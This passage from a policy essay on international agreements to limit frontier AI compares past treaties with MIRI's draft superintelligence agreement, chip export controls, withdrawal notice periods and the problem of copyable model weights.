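Seven supplier countries began to meet in London the next year, and in 1978 the group, which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, published common export rules. France was one of the seven but did not join the NPT until 1992. Suppliers could therefore cooperate against an outsider even if some of them did not belong to the treaty they were protecting. In 1992 the group began to require inspection of all of an importing country's nuclear sites as a condition for major exports.

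The controls slowed India's nuclear power programme, as did poor management and shortages of money at home. India had planned to have 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000 but had less than 3,000. The controls did not make India give up its weapons. It built its own reactors and fuel plants and tested again in 1998, and Pakistan carried out its own tests within weeks. In 2008 the suppliers exempted India from the inspection rule while it remained outside the NPT, partly because they wanted to sell it reactors.

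The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has about 190 members, but four nuclear-armed states are outside it. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Most observers still credit the treaty with keeping the number of nuclear-armed states much lower than it would have been. How good that record is depends on whether a few failures are tolerable.

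### What the cases have in common

| Outsiders | Could members see what they did? | Did they need something members controlled? | Could they join on acceptable terms? | Did members' restraint raise their profits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone: China, India, South Korea | Mostly, apart from smuggling | Yes, most of all the exporters | Yes, after 1990 | Little, once the bans applied |
| Tuna: ships under outside flags | In the market, rarely at sea | Yes, Japanese buyers | Yes | Yes |
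| Oil: Britain, Norway, Mexico | Yes | No | Possibly, but they had no reason to | Yes, greatly |
| Warships: Germany | Yes, though not the exact tonnage | Yes, release from Versailles | No, France refused | No, but it made their ships more useful |
| Nuclear weapons: India | Not until the test | Partly, fuel and equipment | No | No, the gain was in security and status |

Members did best where they controlled something that outsiders needed and also offered terms that outsiders could accept. Members of the ozone and tuna agreements did both. OPEC controlled nothing that Britain or Norway needed. The nuclear suppliers controlled a good deal of what India needed but could offer nothing it wanted more than nuclear weapons, so they delayed its programme without ending it.

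Seeing what outsiders did was less useful by itself, even when everyone could count Britain's oil rigs or Germany's battleships. It helps when members have a response ready, as ICCAT did once it could compare import documents with catches.

Profit explains the outsiders' attitude better than it explains their success in undermining agreements. Oil producers and tuna fleets both made money from the members' restraint and did not want it to end, yet the oil producers did the most damage. Five cases that differ in many ways are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a close follower with its own chips and customers would be hard to influence, as Britain was in 1985, while a developer that rents chips from members' cloud companies would be easier to influence, like a tuna ship that can sell only in Japan.

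### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed AI proposal relies heavily on controlling what outsiders need. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out a full treaty text. MIRI is an American non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP and supervises any training above 10²² FLOP. Members would also have to place every cluster of more than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, or the equivalent in a monitored facility.

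Under the draft agreement, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to states that stay out, and would track sales of other advanced chips. Outsiders could still rent chips inside member countries, under the same monitoring as everyone else, though Scher and colleagues note that members could end these rentals too. They cite as precedents the Nuclear Suppliers Group and CoCom, through which Western countries restricted exports to the Communist bloc during the Cold War. Existing American chip controls take the same approach for one country's benefit. In the draft, the main reward for joining is continued use of chips under supervision.

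Joining is an easy choice for a state that never meant to train the largest models, because it gives up little and keeps the AI services it already uses. A state with serious ambitions in AI would give up a lot by joining and face a high penalty for staying out. In the five-firm example, that combination made failure the best outcome. The draft deals with the two strongest candidates by making them founders with a veto. The two founders could amend the treaty by agreement between themselves, while other members could only suggest changes. India rejected the NPT over a similar inequality.

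If denial fails, the draft allows members to take "Protective Actions" against anyone, member or not, where there is credible evidence that they are trying to build superintelligence. These actions include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, members should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, and argue that stating the threat openly makes it more effective and easier to limit. But the threat is much less believable against an outsider with nuclear weapons, and a state that expects an attack has a strong reason to hide its work.

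The draft has to rely on such measures because failures that other treaties survive would defeat its purpose. Scher and colleagues compare a single superintelligence built by a non-signatory to a mass nuclear exchange. They expect that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next developer would catch up in perhaps two years if both countries paused without enforcing the limit elsewhere.

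An AI agreement would have to prevent smuggling more completely than the ozone treaty did. The damage from smuggled CFCs was proportional to the amount smuggled, so the ozone treaty could succeed with a leak of several per cent. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need two years to reach the banned level of training. At the same price and efficiency, 1,600 chips would cost $50 million and reach it in about a week. Those 1,600 chips are a tiny share of the world's AI chips, and a customs service that stopped 99% of smuggling could still miss them.

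### Market access and shared benefits

Other proposals rely more on making membership attractive. Scholefield and colleagues describe a plan by the governance researcher Robert Trager and others in which an International AI Organisation would certify countries whose rules meet a common standard. To keep its certificate, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with countries that lack one. The plan draws on research finding that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. Nordhaus's climate club uses the same incentive, but with a tariff instead of a ban.

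If the United States and China both took part, few developers could afford to lose the certified market. If only one did, an outsider could sell to the other. OPEC's members would have had the same difficulty boycotting Britain, which could always find a buyer for its oil.

The tuna ships suggest a problem with certifying countries. A developer could move its headquarters to a certified country with weak inspectors, or train in an uncertified country and sell through a subsidiary elsewhere. Inspectors can recognise a reflagged ship by its hull, but a model has no equivalent, and a developer can change it slightly and rename it. Members would therefore need records of individual developers and models as well as countries, including where each model was trained and what it was derived from.

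Scholefield and colleagues also review two kinds of reward. One is a joint research project in which members pool talent and resources. This might also attract technical experts whom the agreement's institutions need. The other is benefit sharing, which gives countries far behind the frontier access to AI technology they could not build themselves. Leading countries may like benefit sharing too, because it can win their companies new customers.

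The ozone fund is an encouraging precedent for benefit sharing, but it paid for substitutes that were much less harmful than CFCs. An AI chip or a capable model is more like the reactor that Canada gave India, because it can be used for dangerous purposes as well as harmless ones. Members could reduce the risk by keeping the chips and the model's parameters themselves and offering supervised services that they can switch off. MIRI's draft would similarly require both founders to consent to sales of chipmaking machines to other members, because a country could join, build up its own chip industry and then leave.

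However, a service is worth less to the country receiving it if members can switch it off. India wanted reactors and fuel that no foreign government could cut off, and a government that fears dependence may want the same for AI. Keeping the power to cut off access makes sharing safer for members, but it may also make the offer less attractive to the outsiders who worry them most.

### When members may leave because an outsider is catching up

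An outsider may still get close, however members treat it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks what members should then be allowed to do. Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries have agreed to limit training compute, while a few states outside the agreement have weaker but real AI programmes. He recommends a five-year agreement that any member may leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

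The four-month notice period is based on a scenario in which an outsider that was far behind acquires enough chips to train at the agreement's limit and starts building a data centre for them. The quickest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members who give notice the day construction starts would be free to train larger models the day the data centre opens. The fastest plan for a one-gigawatt site, the scale of the largest, takes 12 months, so they would be free eight months before it opened. But if members notice a four-month project two months late, they would still be bound by the limit for the data centre's first two months of operation.

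Treaties have required from about three months' to two years' notice of withdrawal. The Washington Naval Treaty required two years, which suited a time when battleships took three or four years to build. Finke reports that 28% of the 86 international agreements in a study had notice periods of four months or less. MIRI's draft would require 12 months' notice, and a departing state would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. A state therefore couldn't stay ahead of an outsider by leaving, so the draft depends on stopping the outsider by other means.

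If China were the outsider and took seven to ten months to catch up after a halt, as estimated earlier, a 12-month notice period could let it overtake American developers before they were free to restart. With a four-month notice period, American developers would keep a lead of roughly three to six months, minus the time they needed to get research going again.

Threats from outsiders have led a signatory to leave an arms treaty. When the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia in 2002, President Bush said that the treaty hindered defence against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks". Russia had not broken the treaty, and neither the terrorists nor the states he meant were parties to it.

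One drawback of an easy exit is that each member knows the others can be gone in four months. It also gives outsiders some control over the agreement. A spoiler could try to break it up by buying chips and starting a conspicuous building site, even if it did not know how to train a frontier model. A free rider would want to show that it was not building such a site. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically reach the frontier, and notes that the four-month figure assumes members cannot prevent or predict an outsider's growth in computing power. Good monitoring of chip sales would therefore let members commit for longer.

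### Where copied software breaks the analogy

All five agreements covered physical goods. A tonne of CFCs or a barrel of oil can be used only once, and tuna has to be brought ashore. A trained model is a file, so once an outsider publishes it, customers in member countries can download it without it going through customs.

The nuclear case is the closest parallel to copying an AI model. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But a buyer of those designs still needed special steel, precision parts, uranium and years of work, and export controls could slow each step. Someone who downloads a model's parameters has the finished product and needs only the chips to run it.

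In MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues accept this limit. They count between 50 and 100 existing models trained above their proposed ceiling and concede that members cannot stop people from using those with public parameters. They would instead try to prevent large improvements by banning more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an older model. By their figures, 16 H100 chips could do that much training in about ten weeks, and a cluster that small would not have to be registered. Members would then have to rely on tips, spies and sales records to find violations, and outsiders who did the same training would not be breaking any promise.

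Knowledge spreads in the same way. According to estimates that Scher and colleagues cite, the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. If that continued for three years, the two-year training run on 16 chips would take 27 days. Ozone negotiators did not have to plan for CFCs becoming 27 times easier to make. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods as well as chips, but it binds only its members. An outsider's researchers could publish a better method, and anyone who read it, inside or outside the agreement, could train a dangerous model with fewer chips.

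Members do keep some control over large-scale use of software. Most businesses run published models through cloud companies, and governments can forbid those companies to host a model that has not passed its tests. Much like Japan's import ban on tuna, this rule would block the route through which most paying customers get the product. It would not stop a criminal from running the model on a private server.
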